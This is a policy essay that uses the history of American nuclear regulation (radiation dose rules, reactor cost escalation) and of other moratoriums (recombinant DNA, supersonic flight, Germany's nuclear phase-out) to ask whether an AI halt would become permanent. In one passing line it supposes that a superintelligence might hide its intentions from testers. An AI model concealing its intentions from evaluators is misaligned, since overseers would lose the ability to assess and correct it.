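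Established firms have the most reason to defend a safety rule when they pay its costs once, at the start. If a rule required them to employ a hundred extra guards indefinitely, they would be glad to see it repealed. Under an AI halt, companies selling permitted models might like a limit that stopped anyone from building better ones, but they would still dislike monthly inspections.

Rules can also pile up because removing them is nobody's job. Legislators and officials write a rule when something goes wrong, then move on to the next problem. Habits can accumulate too, even without new rules. Devanney quotes a 1982 paper by Crowley and Griffith, who visited American nuclear sites and interviewed utility staff, engineers and consultants to find out why costs had risen so fast. They blamed the interaction between NRC and industry staff more than the regulations themselves. Engineers kept using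 expensive methods that the NRC had already accepted, because getting a new method accepted was slow and uncertain. After a decade of this, Crowley and Griffith wrote, people had come to assume that a more complicated method must be safer.

One remedy is an expiry date, which forces someone to argue for keeping a rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has begun attaching conditional expiry dates to some of its regulations, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*.

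### When nobody can prove that something is safe

Barnett expects an AI pause to last because nobody can prove the system is safe. The same problem can keep any rule in place if developers have to prove safety. Crowley and Griffith thought that American nuclear engineers and officials were pursuing "zero risk". The engineers and officials treated every conceivable failure as equally important, however unlikely, and there was always another one to analyze.

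Experience can take a very long time to show that a technology is safe. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of an accident is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 years of operation without an accident. A hundred identical reactors could supply that in thirty years, but a new design starts with no operating record. Crawford gives the example of NuScale, a company with a design for a small reactor. Government advisers worried that boron, which damps the nuclear reaction, might not all return to the core during emergency cooling. NuScale's computer analyses did not convince them. Building a reactor to find out would have required a license, and the company couldn't get a license until it had answered the question.

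Officials had some reason to distrust risk calculations. Crawford notes that analysts once put the chance of serious core damage at less than one in a million for each year a reactor runs. The world then had three major accidents in fewer than 15,000 reactor-years.

### Radiation and the missing stopping point

Critics of nuclear regulation most often illustrate the ratchet with a model of how radiation causes cancer and a rule about how far to reduce doses.

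High doses of radiation cause cancer. Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the risk falls in proportion to the dose and reaches zero only when the dose does. Half the dose carries half the risk, and no dose is too small to matter. The model needs only one number, which American regulators currently take to be 0.00058 cancer deaths per person-rem:

extra deaths = 0.00058 × total dose in person-rem.

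A rem is a unit of radiation dose. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. People in the United States and Britain typically get 0.2 to 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, according to Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear*. American law allows workers up to 5 rem a year.

If 10,000 people each receive an extra 0.1 rem, the total is 1,000 person-rem, and the model predicts 0.58 extra deaths. Nobody could check this by counting deaths, because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, according to an estimate the NRC cites. That is about 2,000 of the 10,000 people, and chance alone could easily move the number by several dozen.

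The effect of low doses therefore remains in dispute. Critics of LNT point out that cells repair damaged DNA and may keep up with the damage when the dose is small or spread over time. An Idaho National Laboratory report found that studies had consistently failed to show significant health effects below 10 rem delivered slowly, according to Nuclear News' *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (2025). But such studies would probably miss a small effect. The NRC still uses a linear model because it knows of no alternative that has scientific consensus. It also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem.

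The rule built on this model is ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), which requires operators to keep doses as far below the legal limit as is reasonable. Under the NRC's definition, what is reasonable depends partly on the available technology and on costs compared with benefits. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it* that ALARA doesn't logically depend on LNT, since operators could weigh costs against benefits using any estimate of the risk. But LNT assumes that every dose does some harm, so under it an operator can never justify stopping by showing that the remaining dose is harmless.

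Devanney thinks that ALARA cancels any cost advantage nuclear power gains, because regulators treat a safety measure as reasonable if the plant can still compete after paying for it. If a reactor could sell electricity for 3 cents a kilowatt-hour when coal power costs 5, the regulator could demand almost 2 cents' worth of extra protection. If an engineer then found a way to save another cent, the regulator could demand that too, so nobody has a reason to invent ways to cut costs. Devanney argues that nuclear costs rose along with the price of fossil fuels in the 1970s, and that the rules stayed when coal became cheaper after 1980.

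Defenders of the American system can reply that it puts a dollar value on each unit of dose avoided. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* currently sets this value at $7,300 per person-rem, in 2025 dollars. That is a 0.00058 risk of death per person-rem multiplied by $12.6 million, the amount the agency assumes society would pay to prevent one death. By that standard, avoiding 1,000 person-rem is worth $7.3 million whatever the price of coal, and a cheaper reactor wouldn't justify more spending on radiation protection.

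The NRC uses the $7,300 to analyze proposed rules and to decide whether the benefits of a safety change at an existing plant justify the cost, not as a general cap on what operators spend. The only figure in the regulations themselves is $1,000 per person-rem, for extra equipment to reduce a plant's routine releases. The NRC adopted it in 1975 as "an interim measure" and had still not updated it by 2022. Consumer prices have risen about sixfold since 1975, so leaving the figure unchanged has loosened the rule in real terms, an exception to the idea that neglect always makes regulation stricter.

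Each nuclear operator chooses its own figure for how much to spend on protecting workers from radiation in everyday decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that these figures vary widely and are generally well above its own. It has attributed this partly to staffing, because a worker who has received less radiation can do more work before reaching the yearly limit, so some of the extra spending may make financial sense for the operator.

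The written rule doesn't work the way Devanney describes, but practice may have moved closer to his description. In a July 2026 proposal to drop ALARA, the NRC concedes that operators were increasingly expected to use any available means of reducing doses, reasonable or not. It wrote this after President Trump had ordered it to reconsider the rule, and in 2021 it had defended ALARA as requiring only reasonable measures. But Joslin and colleagues, who want to keep ALARA, also think that the balancing of costs and benefits has weakened over time.

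It is less clear that the drift cost much. The NRC expects its whole package of changes to radiation rules to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. American reactors generate roughly 780 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the saving is about a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, whereas Devanney has whole cents in mind. The estimate could miss savings on reactors not yet designed. Epstein, in *To unleash nuclear, the NRC must reject LNT, not just ALARA*, puts the cost of unnecessary features at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars per plant. But even $300 million is only 3% of the cost of a $10 billion plant. If regulation made reactors several times more expensive, as Devanney believes, most of the increase probably came from something other than rules on radiation doses.

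### Pressure to loosen

Other forces tend to loosen rules. The savings from a weaker rule often go to a few companies, while the added risk is spread over millions of people, most of whom will never hear of it, so the companies have more reason to hire lobbyists. They also supply much of an agency's information and later hire many of its staff. This can lead the agency to serve the industry it regulates, which economists call "capture". Legislators can also loosen a rule without changing its text, by cutting the budget for inspectors.

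The NRC has sometimes declined to tighten its rules. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, reduced its recommended radiation limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, but the NRC kept its limit at 5 in its 1991 rules. NRC staff proposed a lower limit again in 2012, and the commissioners rejected it. In 2016 the agency dropped its remaining plans to update the radiation rules as it reordered its priorities. Most public comments had opposed those plans, largely on the grounds that the benefits might not justify the costs. A regulator concerned only with avoiding blame would probably have accepted the lower limit.

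Competition between countries also encourages looser rules, because each government fears losing an industry to the others. The NRC's 2026 proposal cites global competition in AI, which needs a lot of electricity, as a reason to act urgently. A halt by one country would face this pressure from the start, while a global halt, as Bostrom noted, would largely avoid it.

A country's institutions affect how easily public alarm turns into rules. *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) compares two countries that both had substantial antinuclear movements. American utilities ordered 231 nuclear plants through 1974 and only 15 after that, while France canceled two plants in all. Delmas and Heiman argue that American opponents, unlike French ones, could go to court, where judges could make policy as strict as a divided Congress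 would tolerate. The same model also allows rules to loosen, since a Congress that came to favor nuclear power would tolerate less strictness from the courts.

South Korea's nuclear regulation seems to have both tightened and loosened. The regulator answers to the prime minister, whom the president appoints. Devanney writes that its behavior changed sharply when an antinuclear president took office in 2017, and changed back when his successor arrived in 2022. He still calls ALARA "a one way process", but his example suggests that a determined government can reverse it.

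### Telling a ratchet from learning

A growing rulebook doesn't prove that there is a ratchet, because rules should get stricter when people discover that something is more dangerous than they thought. A researcher could test for a ratchet by comparing cases in which new evidence showed a hazard to be larger than officials had believed with cases in which it turned out to be smaller by a similar amount. If officials simply adjust rules to fit the evidence, they should loosen them after good news about as often and as quickly as they tighten them after bad news. If there is a ratchet, rules should change mainly after bad news.

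The researcher would also have to allow for changes in how much society values safety. In its latest full revision, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised the value it places on avoiding one person-rem of radiation dose from $2,000 to $5,200, even though it adopted a lower risk figure that counted only deaths. The main reason was that its estimate of what society would pay to prevent a death had risen from $3 million to $9 million, partly through inflation. Rising wealth can tighten rules in this way without a ratchet or new evidence of danger.

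American radiation protection is mixed evidence for a ratchet. After estimates of the cancer risk rose, the expert body recommended a lower limit for workers, but the NRC left its own limit unchanged, whereas a ratchet would have tightened it. According to the NRC, operators still kept reducing doses further below that limit, although the evidence on low doses remained inconclusive. If there was a ratchet, it worked through the vague standard of what was "reasonable" rather than through the numerical limit.

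## How much of nuclear power's rising cost was due to regulation?

Rules on radiation doses probably added little to the cost of American reactors, but they were a small part of nuclear regulation. The NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), also regulated how builders prepared for earthquakes, fires, burst pipes and failed pumps, and how they documented their work. If these rules together made nuclear power too expensive to compete, critics of an AI halt have a real example of precaution crippling an industry, but the example is much weaker if poor management or high interest rates caused most of the cost increase.

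### How much more did reactors cost?

Economists usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest during construction. The American think tank IFP, in *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), puts the overnight cost of plants begun in the late 1960s at $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Plants begun ten years later cost about nine times as much. Other measures show a smaller rise. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff, in *Dismal Science Meets Nuclear Power*, writes that real costs grew sixfold over about fifteen years.

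Building times grew too. American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, and by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200, according to the political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only reactors that American companies have both started and finished this century. Work on the site began in 2009, when the owners expected to spend $14 billion, according to the federal Energy Information Administration. The second reactor opened in 2024, and the pair was finished roughly seven years late, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*, an Associated Press story, puts the total at nearly $35 billion, including $3.7 billion that the original contractor paid to leave the project. Pielke gives the overnight cost as $7,730 per kilowatt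 in 2010 dollars, which puts Vogtle among the more expensive plants in American history.

Regulation caused some of the trouble at Vogtle. In 2009 the NRC required new reactor designs to withstand the impact of an airliner, and Westinghouse had to change the building around its reactor seven years after it had applied for approval. But the Department of Energy's review, as Pielke summarizes it, attributes the trouble to parts that failed tests 40% to 80% of the time, late deliveries, unfinished engineering and workers who had never built a reactor. Nobody had started building one in the United States for thirty years. If regulation caused that gap, it also caused some of the inexperience, though the resulting costs would not be recorded as regulatory costs.

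### The case against the regulators

Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, made the best-known case that regulation was to blame for nuclear power's rising cost in a 1990 book chapter, *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*. He began with companies that had built reactors both before and after costs rose. Commonwealth Edison finished plants for $146 per kilowatt in 1970–71 and for $1,880 in 1985–87. At Duke Power, which had a reputation for efficiency, costs rose nearly tenfold in fourteen years. Inflation explains some of these increases, but far from all, since consumer prices rose only about 2.2-fold between 1973 and 1983. Cohen questioned whether incompetence could be the cause, since the same companies had built cheaply in the early 1970s.

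He answered that the public had become frightened and regulators had responded by adding requirements. By one estimate he cites, these requirements increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41% between the early and late 1970s, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%. The design work, safety analyses and hearings that preceded construction took 16 months in 1967 and 54 months in 1980.

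Cohen thought that the rules raised costs more by changing while plants were half built than by requiring extra steel and concrete. The extra materials can't explain costs that rose several times over. In some plants the walls were already up when a new rule required more equipment inside them, and workers sometimes had to chip out finished concrete. Supervisors used to move a pipe a few inches if it got in the way of a valve. Under the new rules they had to ask the engineers at head office, who reran their earthquake calculations while the pipefitters waited. Some builders guessed at the next rule and added features that nobody required.

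The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a 1981 book by Komanoff that IFP quotes. The rules themselves probably grew less than this. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, points out that the AEC only began publishing such guides in 1970, and that many early ones may have explained requirements that already existed.

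Cohen concluded that regulation had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, apart from inflation. He got this figure by multiplying two increases. Construction costs, adjusted for inflation, had about doubled between 1971 and 1980, and longer building times had about doubled the final cost again, because prices rise and interest accumulates during construction.

The second doubling overstates the effect of delay, because inflation also rose. Cohen's figures show that price rises and interest multiplied the cost of a plant started in 1973 by 1.45, when inflation was 4% and building took eight years. For a plant started in 1980 the multiplier was 3.2, but inflation had risen to 12% and building took twelve years. If inflation had stayed at 4%, going from seven years to twelve would have raised the multiplier by only about a quarter. On that basis, regulation made plants about two and a half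 times as expensive, not four times, and that assumes it caused all of the first doubling and all of the delay.

### Same rules, very different bills

Other figures in Cohen's chapter make it hard to attribute all of the first doubling to regulation. The engineering firm United Engineers regularly estimated for the Department of Energy what a large reactor would cost to build. It based one estimate on the median experience of plants then under construction and another on a small group with the lowest costs. It also estimated the cost of coal plants.

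Cohen's yearly cost growth rates for 1976 to 1988 imply that, after inflation, the typical reactor became about 140% more expensive, the cheapest reactors about 35% and coal plants about 25%. So costs for the cheapest reactors rose only slightly faster than for coal plants, under the same federal rules as other reactors.

Materials cost almost the same for the cheap and typical reactors, and labor accounted for nearly all of the difference in total cost. In 1987, labor cost $1,520 per kilowatt at a typical plant, compared with $660 at a cheap one. On-site supervision cost almost five times as much at the typical plant. Cohen acknowledged that the extra labor costs could not all be a direct result of tighter rules, since the best projects had avoided those costs.

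United Engineers picked the cheap group by cost, so the group's low costs probably reflect luck as well as competent builders' ability to cope with the rules. A plant that was almost finished when a new rule came out might have escaped much of the disruption, while an equally well-run plant at a worse stage of construction had to tear out its pipes.

### Attempts to divide up the blame

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tried to find out where the money went. They first looked at overnight costs for 107 American plants. Engineers expect costs to fall by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total capacity built doubles. In the usual model, cost is proportional to *x*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *x* is the total capacity built so far, and the learning rate is

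1 − 2<sup>−*b*</sup>.

Industry guidelines assume that the cost of nuclear plants falls by several percent with each doubling of capacity. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that in the United States each doubling instead multiplied the cost by about 2.15, a learning rate of −115%. Costs rose within all four of the most common standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest, so companies switching to more expensive designs can't be the only reason for the increase.

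They then split the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72% of the increase. This figure shows what the money was spent on, not why it was needed, so it isn't regulation's share, though people sometimes cite it that way. The 1988 report behind the data attributes the increase to the growing number of safety rules, owners' reactions to them, inflexible quality checks, rework, designs that weren't ready in time and low morale.

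Productivity in nuclear construction also fell. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by 50%. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell only about a fifth or a sixth as fast. Surveys found that craft workers were unproductive for about 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or because another crew was in the way. Some of this was due to bad management, and some to inspectors stopping work and designs repeatedly changing.

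Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much safety rules raised costs only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its direct costs more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed roughly 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site. Safety's full share could be higher, because the research behind the newer, thicker design was also partly about safety, and they counted that separately. IFP misreports the result as at least 30% of the increase for whole plants between 1976 and 1988, but the analysis covered only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost.

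*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent attempt to answer this question, compares the same two model plants that Cohen discussed. One is a well-run 1987 plant, which cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months to build. The other is a typical plant, which cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. With interest at 4%, the difference in cost is $1.31 billion. In the paper's model, the regulator caused 13% of the delay and 22% of the extra cost, while designers and managers caused 41% of the extra cost, construction firms 26% and equipment suppliers 11%.

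The 22% depends heavily on an assumption. Forsyth and colleagues took the cost of redoing work, subtracted the part due to mistakes by designers and builders, and treated the rest as the result of starting with an unfinished design. They then assigned all of that remainder to the regulator, because the NRC so often ordered changes in that period. They describe the exercise as stylized and say that other breakdowns are possible. The 22% also leaves out whatever regulation added to the cost of the well-run plant they used as a starting point, so a rule that made every reactor $300 million more expensive would not appear in their results.

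### Before and after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 partly melted a reactor core and led the NRC to issue hundreds of new requirements. Costs had already been rising for years, so these requirements can't explain the whole increase. According to a 2022 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, construction costs rose by 190% over the period covered by the 48 reactors that builders began from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, add that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident.

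Regulation could still have contributed to these early increases, because rules were already tightening before the accident. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC had to carry out its own environmental reviews. Licensing stopped for about eighteen months. Benson found that construction permits issued before the ruling had taken an average of 14 months, while applications pending at the time of the ruling took 40 and later ones 33. The ruling can't fully explain the delays, since reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s.

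Koomey and colleagues were criticizing the largest collection of reactor cost data at the time. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus had published overnight costs for reactors in seven countries, covering 58% of all reactors ever built, and concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Nordhaus went further in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, writing that costs escalated dramatically only in the United States, after Three Mile Island.

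The critics objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the cost of a project that takes a decade. They said that Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus had not released their data, and that their French total of €73 billion left out €10 billion of construction costs and €23 billion of interest. Above all, they argued that the data did not support the conclusion. After the early demonstration reactors, overnight costs fell in only one of the seven countries, South Korea, where the figures came from the state utility and nobody had audited them.

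Leaving out interest is reasonable when asking what made construction more expensive, since otherwise a change in monetary policy would look like a change in engineering, but it is misleading when asking why utilities stopped buying reactors. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied to this and another critique in *Apples and oranges*, accusing their critics of confusing the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final bills. This charge doesn't answer the objection that costs rose in six of the seven countries. Peter Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, also studied seven countries and found that costs went from falling quickly to rising quickly in the late 1960s and 1970s, in many cases well before the accident.

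Nordhaus returned to the subject in 2024, in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, and now describes two jumps in cost. Reactors finished after the AEC rewrote its rules in response to Calvert Cliffs cost about 25% more than earlier ones and took more than two years longer to build. Reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and finished after it had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it. He accepts that wages, materials and a lack of standard designs played some part, but considers regulation a very significant cause.

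The 2.8 figure almost certainly overstates the effect of the accident. Suppose two companies began reactors in 1970. One was well run and opened in 1976, but the other had so many problems that it was still unfinished in 1979. Only the troubled reactor counts as a post-accident plant, so the later group would look more expensive even if the NRC had changed nothing. Estimates of what the new requirements added to a plant's cost are also far smaller. Cohen says a few percent, and IFP cites 10% more for labor and 15% more for materials. Still, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that productivity on nuclear sites dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, as one would expect if builders suddenly had to redo finished work.

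### Did costs have to rise?

Other countries built similar reactors, and some of them kept costs down. Pielke gives these overnight costs per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars:

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $1,000 (1960s) | $7,730 (Vogtle 3 and 4) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (begun by the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun 1980s–2004) |
| South Korea | about $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,690 (begun 1997), then $1,762–2,061 (begun 2008–13) |
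| China | about $5,180 (begun 1987) | about $1,300 (most recent) |

France falls between the American and Korean cases. Its state utility built 34 reactors of one size, most of them in 65 to 90 months, and costs rose only modestly within that series. They rose more each time France moved to a larger and more complicated design. The latest French design has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and Nordhaus estimates that it needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. The reactor of this design at Flamanville took more than three times as long to build as planned. If Koomey and colleagues are right about the accounts, France's overall cost increase was larger than the official figures suggest.

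South Korea imported nine reactors of three different designs, then settled on one design in 1984 and kept building it. The country's utility has an interest in reporting low costs, but it would have to be hiding a great deal for Korean costs to have risen as American costs did. Chinese costs fell mainly because local factories learned to make parts that had been imported at about twice the price, according to a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that Pielke uses. Labor is also cheaper in both countries. Even with these advantages, the Cato Institute notes, reactors there still cost two to three times as much as coal plants of the same capacity.

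These cases show that reactor costs didn't have to rise the way they did in the United States. They are weaker evidence about whether American regulation was too strict, because South Korea and France differed from the United States in many ways at once. Both countries had one main buyer, few reactor designs, a government that wanted the plants, and far fewer opportunities for opponents to go to court. Their regulators also had fewer reasons to change the rules during construction.

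The difference between strict and changing rules matters for an AI halt. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would not make anyone tear out finished work. But Hanson expects that inspectors would have to lower the limit every year as training became cheaper. Companies making chips or permitted models might then face the kind of uncertainty that hurt American reactor builders.

### Interest rates, demand and bad management

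American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year before the oil crisis of 1973 and grew much more slowly afterwards. Utilities found that they had ordered plants they didn't need. The slowdown is a good explanation for many cancellations, and for why orders fell sharply after 1974, five years before Three Mile Island. It doesn't directly explain why the finished plants cost so much, although a utility with falling sales had less reason to hurry and more trouble raising money.

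High interest rates can't explain the rise in overnight costs, which exclude interest by definition, but they made plants' final costs much higher. By Cohen's figures, inflation and interest would have made up 69% of the final cost of a plant started in 1980. At 15% interest, a dollar spent on engineering twelve years before a plant opened grew to more than five dollars of debt. Regulation that lengthened construction therefore added more to the final cost in 1980 than the same regulation would have in 1965.

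American utilities also bought reactors from four competing manufacturers and customized them. One former NRC project manager, commenting on Pielke's article, recalled that green lights meant "open" in some control rooms and "normal" in others. Standard designs probably would have helped, since a statistical study of France and the United States by Berthélemy and Escobar-Rangel found that standardization reduced costs. But the lack of standardization can't be the main explanation, because American costs rose even when companies repeated a design.

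The evidence on management is stronger. Forsyth and colleagues cite an Energy Information Administration analysis that found overnight costs were 35% lower when a utility managed construction itself than when it hired an outside firm, though perhaps only the more capable utilities tried this. Many contractors were repaid whatever they spent plus a profit, and regulated monopolies could often pass the cost on to their customers. Nordhaus, who mainly blames regulation, agrees that this gave utilities and their suppliers little reason to care about rising costs. In the 1980s the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, observed that some nuclear plants were very successful and produced cheap, reliable electricity, even though no utility would seriously consider ordering another.

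Opponents of nuclear power also caused some delay, though perhaps less than Cohen thought. He describes three years of hearings over the Shoreham plant on Long Island in which opponents read newspaper articles aloud for days. According to Benson, the economist Linda Cohen studied licensing hearings in 1979 and found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 objections on matters of substance. She concluded that most delay came from the NRC staff's own doubts about safety. In Benson's data, operating licenses also took about 9% longer where the state government filed many more documents than usual.

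### What the added rules bought

Some of the early rules filled real gaps. According to IFP, nuclear plant designers had not considered earthquakes at all before a company proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables serving several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. In response, the NRC wrote fire rules that the industry has called excessive ever since.

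Bernard Cohen suspected that the later rules improved safety very little. Research in the late 1970s found that emergency cooling worked better than expected, yet regulators did not loosen the rules. Every extra pipe can also break, and builders privately told him the added complexity had cancelled out the benefits.

Benson provides some of the only quantitative evidence on whether longer licensing reviews made reactors safer. From 1984 onwards, American reactors had to report safety problems, such as unplanned shutdowns or backup equipment that didn't work, by a common standard. Benson found that a reactor whose operating license took 1% longer to review had about 0.4% fewer such reports per month, after allowing for its age, its technology and other conditions. If that relationship held for large changes, a review twice as long would be associated with about 24% fewer reports. He says his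 method can't show that the longer reviews caused the difference. Most of the reports also concern minor problems, and nobody knows how closely these track the chance of a meltdown.

The radiation released at Three Mile Island did very little harm. Nordhaus cites an NRC estimate that two million people received an average of 0.002 rem, or 4,000 person-rem in total. Under the NRC's linear model, that implies about two extra cancer deaths. At the NRC's current dollar value per person-rem, preventing that exposure would have been worth about $29 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of one reactor.

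But regulators mainly want to prevent accidents like Fukushima, which Japan's government has estimated will cost about $200 billion. Ignoring interest, rules that add $1 billion to the cost of a reactor that runs for forty years pay for themselves if they cut its yearly chance of a $200 billion accident by at least 1 in 8,000. Early reactors worldwide had more than one major accident per 5,000 reactor-years, so a reduction that large is conceivable. But the rules would have to remove most of the danger, and nobody has shown that the American rules did.

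### What share can be defended?

United Engineers' estimates can be used to roughly divide up the increase in nuclear costs from 1976 to 1988, when the typical reactor's real cost rose by about 140%. Coal plants' costs rose by 25%, so that much of the increase probably came from wages, materials and other things that affected all construction. The cost of the best-run reactors rose by another 10 percentage points, which can reasonably be attributed to nuclear regulation. The remaining 100 or so points are the gap between the typical reactor and the best-run ones. If regulators caused 22% of that gap, as in the model by Forsyth and colleagues, regulation accounts for about a quarter of the whole increase. If they caused all of it, regulation accounts for about four-fifths.

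This range leaves out the large increase before 1976, when regulation was growing fastest. IFP cites a 1980 analysis that found regulation alone raised costs by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. If that is right, regulation was the main cause of the increase in those years. Coal plants also had to meet new pollution rules in the 1970s, so some of the shared 25 points came from regulation, though not of nuclear power.

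It is reasonable to say that regulation was a major cause of the rise in American costs, and that changing the rules during construction did more harm than requiring extra steel and concrete. The evidence doesn't support Cohen's claim that regulation quadrupled costs. Costs were already rising before Three Mile Island, but this doesn't show that regulation was a minor factor.

A more exact share may not exist, because the causes multiplied each other's effects. For example, a plant might cost $1 billion with loose rules and good management, $1.5 billion with either strict rules or poor management alone, and $2.25 billion with both. Loosening the rules would then save $750 million, or 60% of the increase, and so would replacing the managers. It would therefore be correct to attribute 60% of the increase to either cause.

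## Have strict rules and moratoriums been loosened once in place?

Governments and scientists have loosened strict rules on technology fairly often, some after months and others after more than half a century. But a few bans that began as temporary measures became permanent.

### Gene splicing: a moratorium that ended in seven months

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Researchers complied, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments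 that seemed more dangerous.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. Scientists then tested one of the main fears by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into the weakened bacteria that most laboratories used and giving the bacteria to mice in a high-security laboratory. The mice hardly ever became infected. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

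Scientists had pushed for the moratorium and also pushed to end it. Critics fairly complained that the people judging the danger were the ones who wanted to do the experiments. But outsiders came to a similar conclusion. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments and asked a panel of residents to study the question. After months of testimony, the panel recommended letting the work proceed with slightly stricter safeguards than the NIH required, and the council agreed.

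Fear of recombinant DNA faded quickly because researchers could test the risks on a small scale. Many supporters of an AI halt doubt that anyone could do the same for superintelligence, since it might hide its intentions. The rules on recombinant DNA were also easier to relax because they were NIH guidelines, which the agency could revise on its own. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. If it had passed one, relaxing the rules would have required Congress to act again.

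### Airlines and supersonic jets

From 1938, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between which states and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start a major airline, and granted none. Congress abolished most of these controls in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

Most of the large airlines opposed the change, but economists, consumer groups and politicians from both parties wanted it. Supporters could point to flights within a single state, which the board had no power over. A ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about half as much as one from Boston to Washington, a similar distance.

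Airline deregulation shows that a government can close an old agency against the wishes of the industry it protects. But it is a poor comparison for lifting an AI halt, because the agency that closed, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled prices and competition rather than safety. Congress left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) safety rules in place, so members who voted for deregulation had little reason to fear being blamed for a crash.

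The FAA's ban on civil supersonic flight over land has lasted longer. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) traces the 1973 ban to surveys in which people worried about the noise. But the rule limited speed, so it would have banned even supersonic flights that nobody could hear. A 2018 law required the FAA to review the ban every two years, and the ban stayed in place after those reviews.

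In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight within 180 days. The agency took almost thirteen months to propose a replacement, which would limit noise instead of speed. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*, calls this the agency's first major step toward undoing the ban and reports that the White House wants final noise standards by mid-2027. Aircraft makers had lobbied for the change, and they could now argue that engineers were solving the noise problem that led to the ban. NASA was testing a supersonic aircraft that makes only a quiet "sonic thump", according to Rowe (2026), in *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*.

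It is hard to say how much the ban held back quieter aircraft. Concorde burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it, and American companies may have had little reason to build a rival even without the ban. But the ban also gave them little reason to spend billions on a quiet supersonic jet, since it would still have been illegal over land. A halt on AI training runs above a certain size could similarly reduce the reward for finding a way to make large runs safe, because they would still be forbidden.

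### Temporary bans that became permanent

Barnett cites Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium as a short pause that turned into a long one. Days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel put a three-month hold on a recent extension of reactor lifetimes and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. They never reopened, and that June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

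But Germany's plan to phase out nuclear power predated the moratorium. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law in 2002 that would have closed the reactors by the early 2020s. Merkel's government had extended their lives by an average of twelve years only in late 2010, despite large protests. After Fukushima, it could no longer defend that extension, and the country went back to roughly its earlier timetable. Japan, where the accident happened, also shut down all its reactors for a time, but it began restarting them in 2015. The difference suggests that a pause is most likely to become permanent where a large organized movement already wants that.

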